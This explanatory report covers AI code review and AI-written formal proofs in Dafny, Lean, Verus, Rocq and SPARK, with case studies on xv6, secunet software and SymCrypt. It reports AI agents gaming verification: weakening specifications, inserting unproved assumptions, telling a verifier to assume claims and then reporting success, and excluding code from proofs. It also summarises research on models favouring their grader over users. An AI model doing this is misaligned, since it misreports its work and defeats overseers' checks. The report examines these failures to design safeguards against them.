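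Little overlap between two reviewers' findings can be a sign that many bugs remain. Category Labs, which develops the Monad blockchain, describes a way to estimate how many, borrowed from biologists who count frogs in a pond. If one reviewer finds 20 real bugs and another finds 15, with 5 in common, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 5, or 60. Together the reviewers have found 30 different bugs, so about 30 remain. The method assumes that the reviewers search independently. If they share blind spots, the estimate will be too low.

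Giving an AI reviewer a different kind of evidence may do more than changing the model. Engineers at Category Labs gave Claude Opus 4.8 the code and design for a check on account balances. In repeated trials, it missed a bug that had once crashed a machine on their test network. They then gave the same model a formal specification of the check. When they asked it to outline a proof, it wrote a bogus one, but when they asked for a case that would violate the specification, it found the bug. The trials were few, and the engineers already knew which code was faulty.

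Running the code also gives a reviewer evidence that does not come from the writer. In the study by Yang and colleagues, agents spent only about 8 per cent of their steps running code. Opus 5 did so more often than the GPT models and caught a few bugs that other models had missed. In one case, it built part of the project to prove that a file was missing from the finished product.

A reviewer who only reads a change depends on what its author says about it. In a change to Selenium, a tool for controlling web browsers, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the change description both said what it was meant to do. A reviewer given the original request without the author's explanation would at least not start from the author's mistake.

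### When the writer aims at the checker

How a team uses an AI reviewer's verdicts also affects how many of the approved changes are wrong. Suppose an agent keeps making fresh attempts at a task until the reviewer approves one, and the reviewer has the error rates of Opus in the Django study. If 90 per cent of the attempts are correct, only about 5 per cent of the approved changes will be wrong. If the task is so hard that only 10 per cent are correct, about 81 per cent of the approved changes will be wrong. Retrying until approval selects for errors the reviewer misses, even if the agent does not intend to deceive anyone.

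Training can strengthen this effect. If a model is rewarded whenever a reviewer approves its work, it learns to produce what the reviewer approves, including faults the reviewer tends to miss. This is another way specification gaming can arise.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., July 2026) found that versions of OpenAI's o3 model from later in training sided with their grader over their users or developers more often than earlier versions did. The researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, used a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Because the experiment used an older model and instilled beliefs, it does not show how often today's coding agents behave this way. But it gives teams a reason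 not to use the same AI reviewer both to train a coding agent and to approve its work.

Reviewers could cheat too, for example by looking up the known answer. Yang and colleagues restricted internet access, told their agents not to cheat, and found no cheating in an AI-assisted audit of the records. To guard against gaming by the writer, a team can hide some checks from it, as StrongDM did with its scenarios. Osmani also advises reading an agent's changes to the tests more carefully than its changes to the code.

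### Comparing whole processes

Human reviewers have many of the same weaknesses. They share assumptions with the people whose code they read, as the long-undetected midpoint bug showed, and they approve many changes without comment. AI reviews can be cursory too. At its low effort setting, Opus approved 18 of the 90 Django changes without reasoning before its answer, and 6 of those were wrong. A fair comparison therefore has to measure both how many changes each kind of reviewer actually examines and how well it does so.

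At the firm that set out to double its output, people reviewed 68 per cent of changes in April 2026 and AI reviewed 84 per cent. If people caught half of the bugs in the changes they reviewed and AI caught 72 per cent, as in the open-source projects, people would catch 34 of every 100 bugs and AI would catch 60. If AI did as badly as it did on the private repositories, it would catch around 40 or 45. The human figure may also be too high, since people approved most of the changes they reviewed without writing anything.

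On these numbers, a team that can use only one kind of reviewer would catch more bugs with AI. Yang and colleagues found that AI was also better at catching severe bugs, but people were much better at catching maintainability problems. Osmani adds that a model reviews the code it is given and rarely points out a requirement that nobody wrote down. He wants people to check samples, decide whether a change is worth making, and review closely wherever a failure would do serious harm. Yang and colleagues would leave AI to work alone only on narrow, low-stakes changes.

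Using both kinds of reviewer may also achieve less than the 82 per cent calculated earlier, which assumes that people review just as well when they can see an AI's comments. A controlled experiment cited by Yang and colleagues suggests that they don't. Expert developers who received AI-generated reviews found more minor problems but no more serious ones, and saved no time, because the AI's comments had redirected their attention. A team could test for this on its own code by restoring the changes that introduced old bugs and counting how many of those bugs people find before and after they see the AI's comments.

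## How can a machine-checked proof replace reading the code?

A machine-checked proof shows that a program meets its specification, so people who rely on the program can read the specification instead of the code. A computer can recheck every step of the proof, no matter who wrote it. This makes the proof easier to trust than a reviewer's approval, which doesn't show whether the reviewer missed a bug.

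### A program that finds the largest number

The program below returns the largest value in an array, a list of fixed length. It is written in the style of Dafny, a programming language with a built-in automatic verifier.

```
method Max(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> m >= a[k]
  ensures exists k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && m == a[k]
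{
  m := a[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < a.Length
    invariant 1 <= i <= a.Length
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> m >= a[k]
    invariant exists k :: 0 <= k < i && m == a[k]
  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line states the assumption that the array is not empty. The two `ensures` lines state the postcondition that the result `m` is at least as large as every element of the array and equals one of them. Without the second `ensures` line, a program that returned the largest value plus one would also pass.

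The program takes the first element as the largest so far, then compares it with each later element and keeps the larger of the two. Positions start at zero, so `i` is both the number of elements the program has processed and the position of the next one.

The loop may run any number of times, so a verifier can't follow every pass separately. It relies instead on the loop's invariant: `m` is at least each of the first `i` elements and equals one of them. The verifier then has three statements to prove, which are its proof obligations:

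1. The invariant holds when the loop starts. At that point `i` is 1 and `m` is `a[0]`. The only element so far is `a[0]`, and `m` equals it.
2. Each pass preserves the invariant. Suppose the invariant holds and the program is about to look at `a[i]`. If `a[i]` is greater than `m`, it becomes the new `m`. It is then greater than the old `m`, which was at least every earlier element. If `a[i]` is not greater, `m` stays as it was, so it is at least `a[i]` too and still equals an earlier element. Either way, the invariant holds again after `i` goes up by 1.
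3. When the loop ends, the invariant implies the postcondition. The loop ends when `i` is no longer less than the length of the array. The invariant also says that `i` never exceeds the length, so the two are equal, and "the first `i` elements" now means the whole array.

Together these cover an array of any length, because the invariant holds at the start and no pass can break it. On the array [5, 3, 7], the run looks like this:

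| Point in the run | `i` | `m` | First `i` elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| After looking at 3 | 2 | 5 | 5, 3 |
| After looking at 7 | 3 | 7 | 5, 3, 7 |

In every row, `m` is the largest of the elements listed. The loop stops when `i` reaches 3, and the program returns 7. Dafny also checks that the program never reads outside the array and that the loop eventually stops. The loop must stop because the number of elements left falls by one on each pass.

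Suppose the programmer had started with `m` and `i` both at 0, a common mistake. The program would still return 7 for [5, 3, 7], so a test on that array would pass. But for an array containing only −1, it would return 0, which is not in the array. The proof would fail because the invariant requires `m` to equal one of the first `i` elements before the loop starts, and when `i` is 0 there are none. Loosening the invariant to allow this would make one of the other obligations fail.

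A verifier can also reject a correct program. Without the last invariant in `Max`, Dafny could not have proved that the result is in the array, even though it is. A rejection therefore means either the code is wrong or the annotations are too weak. But a bad invariant can't get wrong code accepted, because the verifier has to prove the invariant too. Someone who wants to use `Max` can therefore skip the body and read only the `requires` and `ensures` lines.

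Reading the specification instead of the code saves little effort for a simple program, but it can save a great deal for a complicated one. A fast sorting program may be long, while its specification only has to require that the output is in order and contains the same elements as the input. But some specifications are no shorter than the code, and a few simply repeat the algorithm.

### Two kinds of tool

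An automatic verifier such as Dafny or Verus passes its proof obligations to a solver, usually Z3. The solver looks for values that would make an obligation false. For the second obligation above, it would look for an array and values of `i` and `m` for which the invariant holds before a pass and fails after it. If the solver can show that none exist, the obligation holds. It may also stop without an answer, in which case the author can add an intermediate statement for it to prove first.

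In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author also writes the reasoning, one step at a time. After each step, Lean displays what is left to prove and which facts are available. For example, the author might split the second obligation into its two cases. In the case where `a[i]` is greater than `m`, Lean would display the goal that `a[i]` is at least as large as every earlier element, along with the known fact that `m` is at least as large as every earlier element. The next step would combine that fact with `a[i] > m` to prove the goal. The proof kernel then checks the finished proof.

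In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) describes a trade-off between automation, which makes proofs quicker to write, and proof assistants, which allow a wider range of mathematical reasoning.

Lean's creator, de Moura, argues that proof assistants suit AI better than automatic verifiers, first because Lean shows the AI the effect of every step, whereas a solver that returns only "pass" or "fail" gives it nothing to learn from. This understates what current verifiers report. Dafny identifies which proof obligation failed and where, and can sometimes supply a counterexample, as Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026) explain in *AxDafny*. *ExVerus* (2026) describes a system in which an AI searches for concrete values that make a Verus proof fail, then uses them to repair it, for about four cents a task. But an automatic verifier still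 does not show how far the solver got, so the AI has to guess which hint would help.

De Moura's second reason is that solver-based proofs are fragile. They can stop working when the solver is updated or when a developer rewords a specification without changing its meaning. He has experience of this because he also created Z3. According to slides from Lean's developers, Z3 helped Microsoft find thousands of defects, but proofs about whole programs broke after minor edits to the code.

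He also points to the small size of the proof kernel. A Dafny result is only as reliable as its solver, Z3, which *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes as a massive program with a known history of bugs.

The main drawback of proof assistants is that someone has to supply all that reasoning. They have also been slow at the routine work of turning code into proof obligations, which, according to the slides, "has not scaled so far". Velvet, a Dafny-style verifier built inside Lean, at first ran about three times slower than Dafny. After the developers redesigned the underlying machinery, Velvet was faster than Dafny on 24 of 27 benchmarks in preliminary results.

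Velvet also shows that the two kinds of tool are converging. Lean now has solver-like automation that produces proofs its kernel can check, so a user can leave much of the routine reasoning to the computer without trusting a large solver.

### Why an untrusted AI can write a trusted proof

Finding a proof is much harder than checking one. Similarly, finding two numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some trial and error, but one multiplication confirms that 83 and 97 do. In `Max`, the hard part was thinking of the invariant, and the three obligations were then routine. Larger programs may need dozens of invariants and intermediate results, called lemmas. Tan reports that published verification projects often needed three to ten lines of proof for every line of code.

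An AI can search for proofs by trial and error, because a wrong guess does no harm. A developer of CertiRocq, a compiler with machine-checked proofs, describes the process in *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 drafted part of a proof, ran it through the proof assistant Rocq, read the error messages and tried again, sometimes for hours unsupervised. In about four days it completed a 7,800-line proof that one stage of the compiler was correct. The developer had once spent several months writing a comparable proof by hand. For Claude's proof, the developer chose what to prove next and gave hints in English when Claude got stuck, but wrote none of the proof.

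This works only if the AI cannot weaken the specification or get around the proof. In Lean, it could write `sorry` in place of a missing proof. In Dafny, it could write `assume false`, from which anything follows, or replace the postcondition with `true`. Such specification gaming does occur. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on verifying whole software projects. Of the specifications that the best agent failed to prove, 14 per cent counted as failures because it had cheated.

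Simple mechanical rules can stop most of this. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) accepted a Lean proof only if the statement to be proved was byte-for-byte identical to the original. They allowed no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms and rechecked every proof in a clean copy of the project. Under these rules, it doesn't matter whether the AI is careless or deceptive, provided that the statement is what people want and the proof kernel is sound.

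### What AI can prove when it has the specification

DafnyBench, one of the older benchmarks, consists of 782 working Dafny programs with their invariants and other hints removed. The AI has to put back enough hints for Dafny to accept each program. The best model succeeded on 68 per cent of the programs in June 2024 and 89 per cent in September 2025. In June 2026, Breen and colleagues reached 92.7 per cent with a system that let Gemini 3.1 Pro revise its answer up to 20 times, compared with 68.5 per cent for the same model on a single attempt.

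In "vericoding", the AI receives a formal specification and writes both the program and its proof. Some benchmarks also ask it to write the specification. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, collected 12,504 specifications and reported success rates of 82 per cent in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean. These figures are for models available in September 2025, and they count a task as solved if any of nine models solved it. The best single model in each language solved 67.5, 30.9 and 17.9 per cent of tasks, respectively.

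The three sets of tasks were also different, so the figures do not show how much harder Lean was than Dafny. In a sample of successful solutions, the researchers found that about 9 per cent of the specifications were too weak and another 15 per cent were poorly translated from another language.

Zhao and colleagues designed AlgoVeri, published in February 2026, to allow a fair comparison between Dafny, Verus and Lean. It has 77 textbook algorithms, each with a specification that means the same in all three languages. A program counted as a success only if it passed the verifier and an AI judge found that it used the requested algorithm and did not cheat. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 40.3 per cent of the algorithms in Dafny, 24.7 per cent in Verus and 7.8 per cent in Lean.

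Results have improved a great deal since then. VeriContest is a set of 1,007 programming-competition problems, each with a Rust program and a specification. When it appeared in May 2026, the best model tested, GPT-5.5, produced a valid Verus proof for 13.95 per cent of the problems on a single attempt. By October, Serbanuta and colleagues had used Claude Opus 5.5 to prove in Lean that the programs for all 1,007 problems were correct. This took 1,325 separate proofs, with a median time of 3.4 minutes and a median cost of $1.20.

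The researchers work at Asymptotic, which makes the tool that translated the programs and specifications into Lean. A faulty translation could have made a proof easier or irrelevant. Test suites confirmed 658 of the translated specifications. For the rest, the team relied on an AI agent's reviews, some of which covered only a sample. The reviews found no specification that was wrong or weaker than the original.

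| Benchmark and model | AI writes | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vericoding, best model for each language | Code and proof | 67.5% | 30.9% | 17.9% |
| AlgoVeri, Gemini 3 Flash | Code and proof | 40.3% | 24.7% | 7.8% |
| AlgoVeri, GPT-5.3 Codex | Code and proof | 42.9% | 11.7% | 11.7% |
| VeriContest, Claude Opus 5.5 | Proof only | Not tested | 98% of 50 problems | 100% of 1,007 problems |

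### Tool, task or model?

Newer models scored lower in Dafny on AlgoVeri (about 40 per cent) than older models did on the vericoding benchmark (67.5 per cent), mainly because AlgoVeri's tasks are harder. Many vericoding tasks involve one simple function, while AlgoVeri includes algorithms that must, for example, keep an entire tree balanced. Verifying such an algorithm requires an invariant about the whole tree, which is much harder to find than one about a single step.

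The differences between languages within AlgoVeri come from the tools and from how well the models could use them. In Dafny, Gemini soon stopped making basic errors and could work on the logic. In Verus, it was still making syntax and type errors after 15 rounds of corrections. In Lean, it often cited theorems that did not exist. Lean was also at a disadvantage because the researchers wrote the specifications to match across languages, which sometimes made them awkward in Lean.

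Some of the extra work in Verus helps catch overflow bugs. Verus uses the fixed-size integers of ordinary Rust programs, so the author must prove that no calculation overflows. Dafny's standard integers have no upper limit, so a proof that used them would not have exposed the midpoint bug.

By October 2026, most of the gap between Verus and Lean had disappeared for the best models, at least on competition problems. Serbanuta and colleagues also gave Opus 5.5 the original Verus task for the 50 problems with the longest known proofs. It solved 18 (36 per cent) on the first attempt, whereas GPT-5.5, an older model, had solved 14 per cent of the whole benchmark, which was easier. Using error messages from Verus, Opus 5.5 solved 49 within ten attempts. Some of the improvement could be memory, because the Verus proofs had been published months earlier. That is less likely for the Lean proofs, which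 did not exist before.

Better search can also greatly increase the share of programs proved correct with the same tool and tasks. In *Goedel-Code-Prover*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to split a Lean proof into simpler lemmas. Before trying to prove a lemma, their system tests it on random inputs and discards it if it fails. Given a program for each AlgoVeri problem, the system proved 62.3 per cent correct in Lean, while much larger general-purpose models proved between 5 and 18 per cent.

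*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) goes further with EasyProver, which lets an AI agent hand parts of a proof to other agents. The hardest proofs used more than 300 of them. With Claude Fable 5, EasyProver either proved or disproved the required statement in all 77 AlgoVeri tasks. These scores are not directly comparable with those in the table, because Li and colleagues supplied the programs and EasyProver's score counts disproofs.

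Ganguly and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, made a harder benchmark. They had an AI write Rust programs for 2,045 problems, translated the programs into Lean and had another AI write statements about them. In a sample of 2,000 statements, EasyProver proved 52.7 per cent within 30 minutes each. It proved 84 per cent of the statements about special cases but 31 per cent of those that set out a program's full contract. Some of the unproved statements may be false, although EasyProver did not disprove any.

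Larger programs are harder still. Ye and colleagues gave agents 43 projects based on real software, with 2,705 specifications in total, and asked them to write both the code and the proofs. GPT-5.5, the best model tested in August 2026, proved 87.3 per cent of the specifications but completed only 27 projects in the 90 minutes allowed. The specifications it failed to prove tended to depend on the same few missing invariants. Newer models would probably do better, as they have on VeriContest.

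Cost is no longer much of an obstacle for small programs. In a second run on VeriContest, Serbanuta and colleagues had GPT-6 Luna, a cheap model, try all 1,325 theorems first. It proved 1,146, and Opus 5.5 proved the rest. The whole run cost about $640. But the researchers do not yet know how well these results carry over to their customers' software, where nobody has written the specification in advance.

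### Properties that are hard to express

The postcondition of `Max` concerns only the value it returns, so proving it establishes nothing about how long the program takes or how much memory it uses. To prove that the encryption program in de Moura's example does not leak its key through its timing, engineers need a mathematical model of the program that includes timing. He thinks this will require specialised languages for timing, memory layout and other hardware details.

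Other properties can be expressed in principle but are awkward to express in current tools. Serbanuta and colleagues had to recode 27 of their 1,007 problems before they could translate them. In one, they replaced a floating-point square root with a whole-number version because their tool had no model of floating-point numbers, which computers usually use to handle fractions. Ye and colleagues left out most systems that run several processes at once, whose specifications were difficult to move into Lean. Nobody has a formal definition of code that is easy to maintain, and human reviewers are still better at judging whether code meets that description.

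### Proofs that break when the code changes

A proof, like a test record, applies only to one version of the program. Suppose a programmer rewrites `Max` to work from the end of the array to the beginning. The postcondition stays the same and every test still passes, but the old invariant describes the elements at the start of the array, so it is now wrong and someone has to find a new one.

Repairing proofs used to take so much expert time that it discouraged engineers from changing proved software. An AI that can write a proof for a dollar or two can often replace a broken one for about the same price. Microsoft is using Lean to verify SymCrypt, its main encryption library, while engineers keep adding optimisations for particular processors. Son Ho, who works on the project, says the team is verifying code faster than it can write it.

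In a large project, one change can break proofs in many other files. Ye and colleagues saw agents rewrite code to make one proof easier, which broke other proofs. In 17 cases, an agent could prove all the specifications for code it was given but failed when it had to write the code itself. In 13 other cases, the agent succeeded only when it wrote the code itself, sometimes because it had chosen code that was easier to prove correct.

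### Correct but too slow

Code that is easy to prove correct is often slow. Breen and colleagues also had their system write Dafny programs for competition problems, translated the proved programs into Python and ran them on the competition's tests. Of 127 proved programs for easy and medium problems, only 38 passed. The other 89 ran out of time or memory, and none gave a wrong answer. The translation partly caused these failures, since Dafny's versions of some data structures are slow in Python. But the specifications also did not require speed, so the AI could satisfy them with a slow method.

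Zhao and colleagues found the same behaviour in AlgoVeri. Dafny accepted 55.8 per cent of Gemini's programs, but the score fell to 40.3 per cent after the AI judge removed those that cheated or used a simpler algorithm than the one requested. An engineer could specify a limit on the number of steps the program takes, though this would make the proof harder. Timing the program on some large inputs is usually easier.

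## How much human work did the largest AI-written proofs need?

Benchmarks give an AI a specification and usually a short program, so their scores leave out much of the work of verifying real software. Two projects from 2026 give a better idea of that work, and both published details of what people did while agents wrote the proofs. Two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) directed agents that proved an entire operating-system kernel correct. At the German security company secunet, a supervisor had agents write and verify encryption and networking software.

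### An operating system in 102 days

xv6 is a small operating system that MIT uses for teaching. Its kernel, the part that controls the hardware and stops programs from interfering with one another, has 6,657 lines of C and assembly language. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, describe how they verified it with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The project took 102 days from the first idea to the finished proof. The proof fills about 1.6 million lines of Rocq, of which tools generated a fifth and agents wrote the rest.

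The main theorem is about what appears on the console, where a user types commands and reads the replies. If the user types `echo hello world`, the system may reply only with `hello world` or with one of a few listed errors, such as a message that the program could not start. It also covers files and power cuts. For example, if a user saves the word "again" in a file and switches the machine off and on, searching that file for the letter "a" must print "again".

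This short statement depends on nearly every part of the system. The kernel has to load the right program from disk, give it memory that no other program can alter, and share eight processor cores among the running programs. It also has to handle an interruption at any instruction and repair the disk's contents after a power cut. A serious fault in any of these could put the wrong text on the console, so the proof has to rule out such faults.

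The theorem restricts what the system may print but does not require it to print anything. A machine that froze at start-up would satisfy it, although anyone can run xv6 and see that it responds. The proof also does not show whether one program could read another's data. If a user types `echo xx > /sh`, which overwrites the program that reads commands, the theorem allows any output from then on, though the kernel's own data stay intact.

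### The bugs in xv6

While writing the specifications and proofs, Kaashoek and Zeldovich found 11 bugs, ten in the kernel and one in `grep`, the program that searches text. Some were simple. xv6 used an integer to count the names that pointed to a file. The integer could overflow, much as in the midpoint bug, and the kernel could then crash when someone deleted one of the names. `grep` stopped without warning at any line of 1,023 or more bytes, because once its buffer was full it tried to read zero more bytes and treated the empty result as the end of the file.

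The developers' tests could not have exposed one of the other bugs, because they ran xv6 only on QEMU, a program that imitates a RISC-V computer. xv6 needed a memory-management feature that the RISC-V standard leaves off by default, but never turned it on. QEMU turns the feature on itself, so xv6 worked there but would have failed on a machine that followed the standard.

Another bug depended on timing. xv6 keeps the details of each file in a numbered record on disk and counts how many processes are using the copy in memory. The fault could arise when process A deleted a file while process B was also working:

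1. A marks the record on disk as free but has not yet lowered the count, which is 1.
2. B creates a new file and gets the same record. The count rises to 2.
3. B deletes its new file. The count falls to 1, so B leaves the record for the last user to free.
4. A lowers the count to 0. It already freed the record in step 1, so it does not free it again.

The record is now marked as in use but belongs to no file, and xv6 cannot reuse it until the next reboot. A test would find this bug only if B did both of its steps in the brief gap between A's steps. Kaashoek and Zeldovich were unsure of their repair at first because it handled records in a way that no other file-system code did. They added it to the public version of xv6 after the proof succeeded.

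### What the authors had to do

The surviving logs contain 6,058 prompts from the two authors, or about 60 a day, totalling 160,091 words. The true figures are somewhat higher, because about 9 per cent of the sessions are missing. Half of the prompts had 13 words or fewer, such as "finish the consoleintr proof", and together they made up at most a quarter of the words. The long prompts were mostly design decisions, in which the authors told an agent which abstraction to use or rejected one it had proposed.

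An abstraction lets a proof refer to a file or directory instead of the disk blocks that store it. Agents rarely introduced good abstractions. Their first specifications for the file system described the contents of individual blocks, so they were very long and easy to break. The agents could not complete the proofs until the researchers made them define files and directories and reason about those instead.

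The authors also had to plan how the proof would deal with several cores running at once. In their method, only one part of the system can own each piece of data at a time. A function that acquires a lock also acquires the data that the lock protects, so its proof can ignore what the other cores are doing. Agents were good at proving a function correct once they knew what data it owned, but bad at working out which parts of the system should own which data.

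Deciding on ownership exposed another of the bugs. Two parts of the kernel could send text to the console, each under its own lock. The agents proved each part correct separately, but the two proofs could not be combined because both required ownership of the same device. Both parts of the kernel could have written to the device at the same time and overfilled its buffer.

Several large tasks failed. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich asked an agent to prove that no user program could harm the kernel, it began to work through every possible instruction and memory content and showed no sign of finishing. They watched such runs for days, then stopped them, discarded the work and started again with a more precise goal. Three parts of the proof took three attempts each. They attributed these failures to their own incomplete understanding of the problem, which improved as they watched the agents struggle.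 They later deliberately asked agents to prove rough specifications that would probably fail, in order to learn where the difficulties lay.

Agents also changed the task to make it easier. One agent that could not prove a function correct changed xv6's code and added an unproved assumption, which hid a bug the agent had not noticed. Early in the project, each function's specification and proof were in the same file, and agents would weaken the specification until the proof worked. The researchers then put each function's specification, code and proof in separate files, so that agents could tell which files not to change.

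With this arrangement, people did not have to check every specification. If an agent made one too weak, the proof of some function that relied on it would usually fail. No other proof relied on the final theorems, so a weakness in them would not show up this way.

### A crash-safety theorem that guaranteed nothing

One of those theorems was supposed to show that the file system survives power cuts. Rocq accepted its proof, but the theorem assumed that the machine always started with a fresh copy of the original disk, instead of the disk as the power cut had left it. The theorem was therefore vacuous, meaning that wrong programs would satisfy it too, such as a file system that scrambled the disk in every power cut.

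An agent had recorded this problem in the project's notes, as one bullet point in a long list of mostly irrelevant details. The authors had not read the whole document. They learned of the problem near the end, when they asked an agent to confirm that all current tasks were complete and to archive their notes. It replied that crash safety was unfinished.

By the end of the project, the design notes came to 165,505 lines in 238 files, about 25 times the length of the kernel. Anyone who read them all would have saved little time. Reading the theorem's assumptions would have been enough to find the flaw, and the authors did not need an agent's help for that. They later corrected the theorem, and in the finished proof each session starts with the disk as it was when the power failed.

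### Security software in SPARK

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote in SPARK, a restricted form of the programming language Ada for software that must be highly reliable. The software includes encryption algorithms, programs for secure connections and a chat client. SPARK's automatic verifier, GNATprove, discharged 49,280 proof obligations. Of these, 5,039 concerned a data structure that a person had written, and the other 44,241 concerned the agents' own code.

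The number of obligations is a poor measure of what the proofs establish, because a single obligation may show only that one addition cannot overflow. For a few components, such as the AES cipher, the proofs show that the code computes the right result. For the newer algorithms designed to resist quantum computers and for the connection protocols, they show only that the code will not fail while running, for example by reading outside an array. Code that passed this check has still computed the wrong result at least twice.

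One case was FrodoKEM, an algorithm that lets two computers agree on a secret key and comes in several sizes. The agent's code always packed two bits of the message into each number, which is correct only for the smallest size. GNATprove completed every required proof, and the code passed the official tests for the smallest size. Only the official tests for the larger sizes exposed the mistake.

The other fault was in SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. To make each encryption key, SSH joins four values in a fixed order and scrambles them with a hash function. The agent swapped the second and third values, and GNATprove again discharged every proof obligation. The fault appeared when the agent's program connected to OpenSSH, an independent and widely used implementation. The opening exchange succeeded because it does not use these keys, but the first encrypted message came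 out wrong. Two copies of the agent's program would have made the same swap and communicated without error, so the test exposed the fault only because someone else had written OpenSSH.

Neither fault violated anything the agent had specified. A specification of the correct results could have caught both, unless the agent had copied the same misreading into it.

When the agent could not prove some statements about another encryption algorithm, it told the verifier to assume they were true and reported success. A person noticed, and Philipp added a rule against this to the agent's instructions. The agent later achieved much the same effect by excluding whole sections of code from the proof. Some code, such as code that handles network connections, has to be excluded, so a simple automatic ban would not work and people still have to check what the agent leaves out.

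The supervisor wrote no code, specifications or proof steps. They chose among designs the agent proposed, gave general advice, reviewed the results and recognised when a tool could no longer help. For example, when GNATprove's solvers could not prove two statements about rearranging bits and bytes, the supervisor had the agent switch to the proof assistant Isabelle, where the agent wrote both proofs.

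Three components (FrodoKEM, another key-exchange algorithm and SSH) required about 16 hours of supervision and €150 of AI usage. Philipp estimates that supervising agents took 20 to 40 times less effort than verification by hand, but the estimate is based only on FrodoKEM. A junior developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 hours, to write and verify a comparable version, while supervising the agent took about six hours, a factor of 40. Including time spent on review and on improving the agent's instructions lowers the factor to about 20.

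Philipp calls the comparison illustrative. An experienced developer might have been faster than the junior one. Both versions had only the weaker kind of proof, which did not detect the agent's encoding fault. The comparison therefore shows how little effort it takes with an agent to produce code that will not crash, but it is much weaker evidence of the effort needed to produce code proved to compute the right keys.

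### Encryption software at Microsoft

Microsoft aims for the stronger kind of proof in its work on its encryption library, SymCrypt. Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, report that this work now covers 16,680 lines of Rust, some of them experimental. A tool translates the Rust code into Lean. People and agents also transcribe each published encryption standard into Lean, line by line where possible, so that a reviewer can compare the two versions of the standard. Agents then prove that the translated code does what the transcribed standard prescribes.

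The project has about 237,000 lines of Lean, but people have to check only a small part of it closely. The core specifications are 2,827 lines long, about a sixth the length of the Rust code. Reviewers also read the main theorems to check that they cover everything the code should do. An agent working on a proof may not change the specifications, the assumptions or the code without a person's approval. Ho and colleagues found that the models still tried to add unsound assumptions or weaken what they had to prove.

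The proofs exposed a dangerous fault in a version of FrodoKEM. One function should return all ones if two lists of numbers match and all zeros if they differ. It shifted a number by 8 bits instead of 16, so it could return some ones for lists that differed. The program could then return a value that depended on the secret even after a check had failed. The function still gave the right answer for matching lists, so tests that used only valid messages would have passed.

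An agent could not complete the proof of SymCrypt's code for the SHA-3 hash function when a program requests output in several pieces, because the code sometimes overwrote bytes it had just produced. The agent drafted a bug report and suggested a one-line repair. SymCrypt's engineers found the same bug independently by differential testing, so good tests were enough to find it.

Early in the project, verifying one layer of a single algorithm took about six months. Now an agent needs about a week to specify, write and verify a whole new algorithm, and people spend a few days reviewing the result. Ho and colleagues do not calculate a productivity gain from this, because their tools and the agents both improved throughout the project. They estimate that AI usage costs a few dollars per line of Rust. At three dollars a line, verifying all the code from scratch would cost about $50,000.

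### Cost per line

The usual benchmark for verification effort is seL4, an operating-system kernel whose developers published its proof in 2009. Kleppmann writes that verifying its 8,700 lines took about 20 person-years, or half a person-day per line.

If Kaashoek and Zeldovich both worked eight hours on all 102 days, they spent 204 person-days on 6,657 lines. That is about 15 minutes per line, compared with four hours for seL4. At Microsoft, the algorithms average about 1,800 lines of code. If "a few days" of review means three person-days, adding an algorithm takes less than a minute of human work per line.

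| Project | Code | Human effort | Person-days per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,700 lines | About 20 person-years | 0.5 |
| xv6 | 6,657 lines | At most 204 person-days | At most 0.03 |
| One new SymCrypt algorithm | About 1,800 lines | About 3 person-days | About 0.002 |

The Microsoft figure leaves out the years of work on the tools, while the xv6 figure includes building the framework for the proof. Even the two kernel proofs are only loosely comparable, because they establish different things. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel follows a detailed specification, but it covers only one processor core and leaves out devices that write directly to memory. The xv6 proof covers several cores and such devices, but it does not show that programs keep making progress or, as later seL4 proofs do, that untrusted components cannot interfere with critical ones.

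The researchers were also unusually well qualified. Kaashoek co-wrote xv6, and both have published work on verified file systems since 2015. They could recognise a bad abstraction and knew what a better one might look like. Less experienced engineers with the same agents would probably have taken much longer, or might never have finished.

They also had better tools than the seL4 team. Their proof builds on Iris, a framework for reasoning about programs that run at the same time, and on an existing formal description of RISC-V processors. Neither was available in 2009. Part of the saving comes from this earlier human work, but we don't know how much, because nobody has verified xv6 without AI.

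The cost in money is also uncertain. The authors paid less than $3,000 for Claude subscriptions, plus an unreported amount for rented computers. Subscriptions have a fixed price, and the agents ran for more than 2,000 hours in total, so the same work would probably have cost far more at pay-per-use rates. Even then, it would have cost much less than 20 years of an engineer's salary.

### Which human work shrank?

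People now write almost none of the individual steps of proofs. In July 2025, engineers at Category Labs spent four person-weeks on a Rocq proof about their blockchain because agents were still poor at such proofs. In 2026 they guessed that agents could do more than 95 per cent of the work and that the job would take less than a week.

Repairing proofs also takes much less work than it used to. The xv6 proof is about the compiled program, so even a small change to the source code can move addresses and break proofs throughout the project. The code went through 26 updates, and logs survive for 25 of them. Among those, the typical repair took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts. The slowest took about 12 hours because that change also altered what the code had to do. Agents later translated the whole proof from Rocq to Lean with far less supervision than the original had needed. One of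 the researchers barely noticed the switch, apart from the faster checking.

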